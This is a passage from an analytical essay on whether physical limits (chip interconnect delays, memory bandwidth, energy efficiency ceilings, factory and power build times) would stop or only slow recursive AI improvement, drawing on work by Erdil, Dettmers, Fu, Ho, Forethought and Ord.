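About 2.2 billion such batches fit in three months, for a total of 8.8 × 10¹⁵ tokens. By the usual rule of 20 training tokens per stored number, the largest model trainable in that time has 4.4 × 10¹⁴ stored numbers. Training takes 6 operations per stored number for each token, or about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP in total. Extra chips can't raise this limit, because they would only wait for one another.

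The limit grows with the square of the number of tokens a run can process, because a larger model also needs more tokens. Doubling the length of the run, doubling the batch size, or halving the delay would each quadruple the limit. This makes the calculation sensitive to its inputs, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph say it could be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred.

They simulated several improvements in hardware to see how far each would raise the point at which efficiency starts to fall.

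| Hardware | Efficiency starts to fall at |
|---|---|
| H100s as sold | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| All delays cut tenfold | 1 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| The fastest links between all chips, not just those in one machine | 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Both | 5 × 10³¹ FLOP |

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think engineers could cut the delays by about tenfold at most without a very different technology. Better training methods could bring larger gains. Models with fewer, wider layers have fewer steps that must wait for one another. Larger batches would help even more. Researchers at DeepSeek have reported that the useful batch size grows much faster with the size of the run than Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed. If so, training could stay efficient up to 3 × 10³³ FLOP, though the two consider this rather optimistic.

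Manufacturers are already using the fast links to connect more chips. The usual H100 machine connected 8 chips this way, and a Rubin rack connects 72. Nesov notes in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* that Google's Ironwood chips work in groups of up to 9,216 and that Nvidia plans a 576-chip system for 2027.

Training runs were growing 4.2-fold a year when Erdil and Schneider-Joseph wrote their paper. If runs have kept growing at that rate since Grok 4 in 2025, they will reach 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in early 2028. Money may run out before the hard limit matters, because even a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would cost over a trillion dollars at September 2024 rental prices. Cotra's human-lifetime anchor is below the point where efficiency falls. Her short-horizon anchor is above the hard limit with 2020 methods, but at Crox's rate of improvement it had dropped well below that limit by 2025.

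### The brain pays for communication too

William Levy and Victoria Calvert (2021) estimated that the human cortex uses 0.1 watts for computation and 3.5 watts for long-distance communication, 35 times as much. They defined communication as sending spikes along nerve fibres and releasing the chemicals that carry signals across synapses, and computation as roughly what a neuron does with the signals after they arrive. Counting the release of these chemicals as computation would lower the ratio.

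The brain saves energy by storing information where it uses it. A synapse's strength is a property of the synapse itself, so the brain doesn't have to fetch it, whereas a conventional computer imitating the brain would have to fetch it from memory. Carlsmith estimates that 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arrive at synapses every second. If the computer fetched one byte for each, it would need a bandwidth of 10 to 1,000 terabytes per second. The 347 Rubin chips that could hold 100 terabytes have a combined bandwidth of about 7,600 terabytes per second. A machine with enough fast memory for every synapse would therefore have enough bandwidth, as long as it fetched only the strengths of synapses that had received a spike. It would still use far more electricity than the brain.

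### Dettmers's case against human-level AI

In December 2025 Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist known for methods of running AI models with fewer bits per number, argued in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* that physical limits on moving information rule out human-level AI. He wrote that useful computation requires bringing distant information together and then combining it. Smaller transistors make combining information much more efficient but do little to help move it. Memory already takes up most of a chip's area, and although a manufacturer could easily add more arithmetic circuits, they would never get enough data.

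He concluded from this that graphics chips have stopped improving meaningfully. He thought their performance for the money peaked around 2018, and that later gains came from features designers can add only once, such as tensor cores, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and numbers stored in fewer bits. He expected improvements in how engineers connect chips within a rack to run out in 2026 or 2027. He also held that steady progress in AI takes exponentially growing resources, which better chips used to supply cheaply but developers now have to pay for. He thought this left "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling".

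Shortening numbers is the best example of a gain that designers can't repeat for long. Going from 16 bits to 4 fit four times as many numbers in the same space, but going from 4 to 1 would be the last step of that size, and Dettmers's research found that about 4 bits is usually best. Arithmetic per dollar rose by only a third between the graphics cards of 2020 and 2025, which also supports his view.

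Dettmers's conclusion doesn't follow, however. The high cost of moving data makes a computer expensive, but it rules out a machine of human ability only if that machine would have to move more data than anyone could pay for. He doesn't estimate how much it would have to move. The brain runs on 20 watts, even though it uses most of its signalling energy for communication. He also argues that human brains are at a physical limit, because a pregnant woman couldn't eat enough to support a larger one. That limit applies to bodies, and a 100-megawatt data centre has five million times the brain's power supply.

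He also counts physical work as part of human-level ability and thinks that collecting data to train robots is too expensive. This argument is separate from the one about moving information, and it doesn't apply if human-level ability means only intellectual work. He doesn't deny that AI is useful. In January 2026 he urged people to use AI agents and said that an AI model had produced more than 95% of his essay's text from his dictation.

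### Fu's reply and the evidence from 2026

Dan Fu, who leads the team that writes low-level programs for graphics chips at the company Together AI, replied within days. He accepted that the constraints are real but thought developers were far from reaching them. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his evidence that large training runs often achieve only about 20% of their chips' peak speed, and that running a model often achieves less than 10%. He added that the models people were judging had been trained on old hardware, before developers had clusters of more than 100,000 of the latest chips. When the two men debated on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), Fu also said that AI agents had become good enough to help write programs that would use the chips better.

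Meta's own figures confirm the 20%. Nesov quotes the company's announcement that it trained Llama 4 Behemoth at 390 trillion operations per second on each chip. The chips were H100s, which can do almost 2,000 trillion with the 8-bit numbers Meta used. But Meta had reached about 400 trillion with 16-bit numbers when it trained Llama 3, so the switch to 8 bits doubled the peak speed without raising the actual speed. Some of the capacity that Fu hopes to recover is unused because data doesn't reach the chips fast enough, which is Dettmers's point. The limit is even clearer when a chip runs a model. In the Llama example, a single request uses about half a percent of a Rubin chip's arithmetic capacity, no matter how good the software is.

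Using the chips fully would make training five times as efficient, but no real program does this. At a growth rate of 4.2-fold a year, a fivefold gain equals about 13 months of growth, so Fu's utilisation figures contradict Dettmers's forecast of one or two more years less than they seem to.

His point about old hardware is stronger. Each of the two largest AI sites of 2026 can do about 10²¹ operations per second at 16 bits. In a three-month run at 20% of that speed, one site would perform 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, three times Epoch's estimate for training Grok 4. Rubin was not due until the second half of 2026, so few models trained on it are likely to appear before 2027.

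Rubin has also weakened the claim that chips no longer improve meaningfully. Much of the improvement came from better HBM, which Dettmers did allow for. But 2.74 times the bandwidth lets a chip generate text almost three times as fast for a single user, a large gain on the bottleneck he described. Energy efficiency has also improved. An H100 server uses about 1.25 picojoules per 16-bit operation at peak speed, while NVIDIA's Rubin data centre would use 0.63, including its cooling and networks.

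The essay followed posts in which Dettmers suggested that Google's Gemini might signal a plateau in AI progress. No plateau appeared in the following months. By Anthropic's measures, its models got better at choosing the next step in a research project and came to lead a much larger share of the company's own research. These measurements are evidence against a plateau, but they come from one company and don't separate the effect of more computation from that of better methods, so they don't settle how long scaling can continue. Dettmers's two years end in December 2027, shortly before training runs would reach the size at which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect H100s to lose efficiency.

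## Whether the limits stop recursive improvement or slow it

Dettmers showed that moving data is expensive and concluded that AI would soon stop improving. But people can go on making improvements that cost more each time, as chip companies have for decades. Limits can affect recursive improvement in three ways:

- A ceiling is a level that no machine can exceed, however much anyone spends.
- A rising cost means that each improvement takes more research, money or electricity than the one before.
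- A minimum generation time means that designers can't finish a round of improvement any sooner, however many of them there are.

Only an upper limit on performance stops recursive improvement completely. A minimum time for producing each generation of computers slows it, as does a rise in the resources each improvement requires. If those requirements rise fast enough, progress can become so slow that it has effectively stopped.

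### Which limits do what

| Limit | How it acts |
|---|---|
| Bekenstein bound on information | Ceiling for an object of given size and energy |
| Landauer's limit on erasing bits | Ceiling on operations per joule, unless the computer is reversible |
| Ideas getting harder to find | Rising cost |
| Memory cells that engineers can hardly shrink | Rising cost |
| Chips losing efficiency in very large training runs | Rising cost |
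| Six months to manufacture a new chip design | Minimum generation time |
| Experiments that nobody can simulate | Minimum generation time |

A limit on one quantity may only mean that more of another is needed. Landauer's limit caps the number of operations a conventional chip can do per joule, but its owner can run more operations by buying more energy. Similarly, a developer can exceed Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's limit on a three-month training run by training for longer.

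Because these effects differ, evidence for one is not evidence for another. The black hole that Roberts described is a ceiling, but it is too distant to show that progress will be slow before computers reach it. Thorstad's evidence that research gets less productive shows that each advance takes more effort, but Moore's law continued for decades while this was happening. Ord showed that a minimum generation time rules out infinite growth in a finite time, yet machines that doubled in performance every six months would still improve a millionfold in ten years.

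Designers can escape some ceilings by changing technology, as flash manufacturers did when they began stacking cells, but the Bekenstein bound applies to every technology. Ord points out that an intelligence explosion could end much earlier than perfect rationality, where people often imagine it ending. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may fall far short of the best program for the same chip. Machines could also run out of training data on subjects that people rarely write down, or be held back by flaws in the AI that started the process, so two explosions could end at different levels.

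Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, list limits from physics, logic and the theory of computation that would bind even a machine more capable than large organisations of people. The authors, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, admit that it is hard to infer from these limits whether such a machine could, for example, cure ageing. They also list limits on time, since a machine studying how an organism or an economy responds to a change has to wait for the response unless it can simulate the system precisely enough.

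### How much better conventional chips can get

The ceiling on the energy efficiency of conventional chips is much closer than the fundamental limits. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated this ceiling in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) by calculating the least energy a chip could use for one 4-bit operation. They added together the two largest uses of energy, switching transistors and charging the wires between them.

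For the transistors, they multiplied the energy of one switch by the number of switches in an operation. They estimated that one switch uses between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules. Even the low figure is about ten times Landauer's minimum, because a transistor that used much less would be unreliable. They allowed for 30 to 3,000 switches per operation, because a very lean circuit for multiplying 4-bit numbers has about 300 transistors, of which a tenth might switch each time.

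For the wires, the energy per operation is

C × L × N × V²,

where C is the capacitance per metre of wire, L the average length of a wire, N the number of wires charged and V the voltage. They assumed that engineers could cut C by at most a factor of ten and lower V from about 0.7 volts to somewhere between 0.1 and 0.6.

Drawing random values from all these ranges gave a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. Energy per operation grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so this corresponds to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule, or 207 times the H100's efficiency. The uncertainty is about a factor of five either way, giving a range of 40 to 1,000 times.

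A 207-fold improvement is 7.7 doublings. Ho and colleagues cite a doubling time of 2.7 years for the efficiency of graphics chips. At that rate, the headroom would last about 21 years from the H100's launch in 2022. The range of 40-fold to 1,000-fold gives 14 to 27 years.

A ceiling on efficiency also limits how cheap computing can become. In August 2023 an H100 cost about $30,000, and running it for five years took about $3,000 of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If chips became free but no more efficient, computing would be only 11 times cheaper. With the full 207-fold efficiency gain as well, electricity for the same work would cost about $15, and computing would be 2,300 times cheaper, or about 11 doublings in computing per dollar. Reducing the cost further would take cheaper electricity or a different kind of chip. Ho and colleagues' ceiling applies to only one technology,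 because they left out reversible computers, analogue chips and chips that calculate inside their memory.

### Improvement through software, chip technology and chip production

Forethought, a research institute in Oxford, has made the broadest estimates of headroom. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish three feedback loops in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*. In the software loop, AI improves the methods for training and running AI. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, so each chip gets better. In the chip production loop, AI and robots make more chips, which includes building the factories and mining the materials.

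They measure headroom in effective compute, which counts better methods as additional hardware. If a new method halves the computation needed for a result, effective compute doubles.

| Loop | Main delay in each round | Chance that the loop alone keeps accelerating | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a model | 50% | 10¹² |
| Chip technology | Many months to introduce a design and make enough chips | 65% | 10⁶ |
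| Chip production | Years to build factories | 80% | 10⁵ on Earth |

Davidson and colleagues call these numbers very rough, and the percentages leave out regulation and other human obstacles. In their estimates, the slower loops are more likely to accelerate. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots if materials don't run short, but twice as much software research may not double the efficiency of software. The main threat to acceleration in software is therefore that new ideas get harder to find, while for factories the minimum time needed to build each generation matters more.

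Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a self-described rough note, gives the reasoning behind the headroom figures. For software, it assumes that training the first AI to match top human experts takes 10²⁹ FLOP. A person learns using about 10²⁴ FLOP, so matching human learning efficiency would be a 100,000-fold improvement. The note then adds a factor of 10⁴ to 10¹⁰ for learning more efficiently than people do, since people spend little of their lives studying and evolution is unlikely to have found the best way to learn. Multiplying the two factors gives a range of improvement centered on 10¹².

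Both steps are uncertain, because the second is largely a judgement and the first depends on how wasteful the starting model is. If developers reached human level with Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the headroom would fall to about 5 × 10⁹. Developers who reach human level sooner through better methods would have less improvement left to make.

Forethought's figure for conventional chips, a factor of about 200, comes from Ho and colleagues, so it is not independent evidence. Its larger figure comes from Landauer's limit. A joule is enough to erase about 3 × 10²⁰ bits, so if an 8-bit operation erases only ten bits, a chip could do 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, about 3 million times what Forethought takes as today's level. Ten bits is very few, because by Ho and colleagues' rule an 8-bit multiplier would switch at least about 120 transistors. If each switch erased a bit, the possible gain would fall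 to a factor of 250,000. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) treats limits on this scale as conceptual reference points, far beyond current hardware.

The estimate for chip production is based on the energy available. AI chips used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity, and Forethought assumes this share could grow a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy captures now, which brings the combined increase to a factor of 300,000. Capturing all of the Sun's output would multiply that by another billion. Neither figure accounts for the cost of land, materials and panels.

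The estimates for the three loops multiply to a possible 10²³-fold increase without leaving Earth. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute already grows about tenfold a year, because hardware improves 1.5-fold, spending grows 2.5-fold and methods become 3 times as efficient. If that pace continued, effective compute would reach that limit in only 23 years, even without an intelligence explosion.

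A large increase in effective compute may bring only a modest gain in ability. Davidson and colleagues equate a thousandfold increase with one step like that from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so the estimated trillionfold headroom in software amounts to four such steps. Genewein and colleagues say nobody knows whether ability will grow in proportion to effective compute or much more slowly. The estimates therefore leave room for machines to improve a great deal, but they don't show how far machines would surpass people.

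### An example with a minimum time and a ceiling

In the earlier example, the designers run on the computers they design, and their first doubling takes 18 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The next table gives the months for each doubling without limits, then with a minimum of six months per generation, and then with no minimum but with work that grows at two different rates.

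| Performance reached | No limit | Six-month minimum | Work grows 1.5-fold per doubling | Work grows 2.5-fold per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 4 | 9 | 9 | 13.5 | 22.5 |
| 8 | 4.5 | 6 | 10.1 | 28.1 |
| 16 | 2.3 | 6 | 7.6 | 35.2 |
| 32 | 1.1 | 6 | 5.7 | 43.9 |
| 64 | 0.6 | 6 | 4.3 | 54.9 |
| 128 | 0.3 | 6 | 3.2 | 68.7 |
| Total | 36 | 57 | 62 | 271 |

The six-month minimum delays the seventh doubling by 21 months. A ceiling at 100 times the starting performance would prevent the seventh doubling, which would require 128 times the starting performance. It would not necessarily delay the first six, which reach 64 times.

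The growth in work from one doubling to the next matters most, because it determines whether generations get shorter or longer. They get shorter only if the work per doubling grows less than twofold, meaning that the returns parameter r is above 1. If it grows 2.5-fold, seven doublings take more than 22 years, and machines might never get near the physical limits.

If machines could do all the work of chip research, and the work needed for each doubling kept growing by its historical 14%, seven doublings would take 41 months. The six-month minimum for each doubling raises this to 58 months, so for chips the minimum could matter more than the growing work. The ceiling's exact position matters little if it is as far away as Forethought thinks. With a ceiling at a trillion times the starting level and the same six-month minimum, machines would complete 39 doublings in about 21 years before reaching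 it, even if the work did not get harder.

Improvements usually get harder as designers approach a ceiling, rather than stopping abruptly there as in the example. Burtsev models this with a difficulty of 2/(1 − x), where x is the fraction of the way to the ceiling, measured on a logarithmic scale. If each gain gives later research a boost of 5, his threshold number (boost divided by difficulty) starts at 2.5 and falls to 1 when x is 0.6. The feedback would then stop sustaining itself with 40% of the distance left. Machines would still improve, but more and more slowly unless a scientific advance raised the ceiling.

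### Software improves quickly but runs on existing hardware

The strongest reason to expect fast improvement despite physical limits is that better software needs no new factories. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the computation needed to match GPT-2's performance at predicting text fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. New designs can also move less data. DeepSeek's, for example, cut the cache roughly tenfold. An answer can therefore take less time and energy even if moving each byte takes as much as before.

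Better software could shorten the generation time too. If training takes three months, methods ten times as efficient could train an equally good model in nine days. So far, developers have mostly used such gains to train better models. They can't use the same gain to both shorten training and improve the model, so shorter generations would bring smaller improvements.

Researchers have to test new methods on the chips they already have. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates conflict on whether more machine researchers could make up for a lack of chips, and Chen and colleagues call that question the empirical crux of the debate. Cunningham and colleagues add that better methods have historically depended on growing amounts of computing, and that shortages of electricity or capital may slow that growth.

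Adding hardware is slow, as the shortage of wafers for memory chips shows. Electricity is another obstacle. Roberts calculates that a million servers with eight H100s each would need 10 gigawatts before cooling, about as much as New York City uses at its summer peak. Utilities take years to build power stations and lines on that scale.

Davidson and colleagues reply that machines would automate the quickest steps first and use the resulting progress to shorten the slow ones. They also think the slowest steps, such as basic research on materials, contribute only a small part of the progress. Ord is more doubtful about the quick steps. Feedback loops range from decades, for a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips, to seconds, for an AI that rewrites the program through which it uses its tools. An AI that rewrote only that program would soon run out of useful changes,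 because the model itself would stay the same.

It is very uncertain how short the slow steps could become. As evidence that factories might eventually double computing power in days, Davidson and colleagues cite fruit flies, which can go from two adults to about 200 in eight days, each with a working brain. Flies do copy a small computer quickly, but their brains can't run arbitrary programs, and they start with food that is ready to eat. Davidson and colleagues consider Bostrom's scenario of a leap to superintelligence within minutes, hours or days very unlikely in the near future, partly because training a new model takes about three months.

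Researchers who take the software loop seriously often expect a large but finite burst of progress. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, Davidson estimated in March 2025 that the loop would most likely produce three years of AI progress in one year, and might produce ten. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, Epoch AI considers it plausible that automated research would make AI much better very quickly, because the bottlenecks don't clearly seem strong enough to prevent it. Epoch is less sure that a great many expert machines could then produce radically new physical technologies within a couple of years.

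I think the case for slowing is much stronger than the case for stopping.

Tests, factories and power stations take time and money, which slows improvement but doesn't limit how far machines can eventually improve. The known physical limits are well above what present hardware can do.

### How to tell a brake from a stop

Past growth gives little warning of a ceiling. Ord uses the standard equation for growth that levels off,

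dA/dt = kA − kA²/K,

where K is the ceiling. The percentage growth rate is k × (1 − A/K), so when ability is at a tenth of the ceiling, growth has slowed by only 10%. At half the ceiling, it has slowed by 50%. Between those two points ability grows only fivefold, which is little more than two doublings. If a doubling took six months, people would have less than two years between a barely noticeable slowdown and an obvious one.

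Researchers can learn why progress has slowed by changing the inputs. If progress recovers when a laboratory doubles its researchers or its chips, it slowed because each improvement needed more resources than the last. If extra resources make no difference but each new generation still brings the usual gain, the process has probably reached a minimum generation time. A ceiling is likely only if the gains shrink towards nothing, however many resources are added and however long researchers wait. Even then, the ceiling may apply to only one method, so researchers would have to check whether quite different methods stall at the same level.

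Outsiders lack most of the data for such comparisons. Ord suggests requiring the leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training. Cunningham and colleagues want the laboratories to publish how fast their methods become more efficient, how they divide research spending among staff, data and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

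According to public figures, an H100 server does about 1.6 × 10¹² 8-bit operations per joule at peak speed, and NVIDIA's Rubin data centre would do about 7 × 10¹², more than four times as many. Ho and colleagues' ceiling, converted to 8 bits, is about 170 times Rubin's figure. On Ord's curve, a ceiling that far away would slow growth by less than 1%. If the next few generations of chips improve much more slowly, rising costs will be a more likely explanation than the ceiling.
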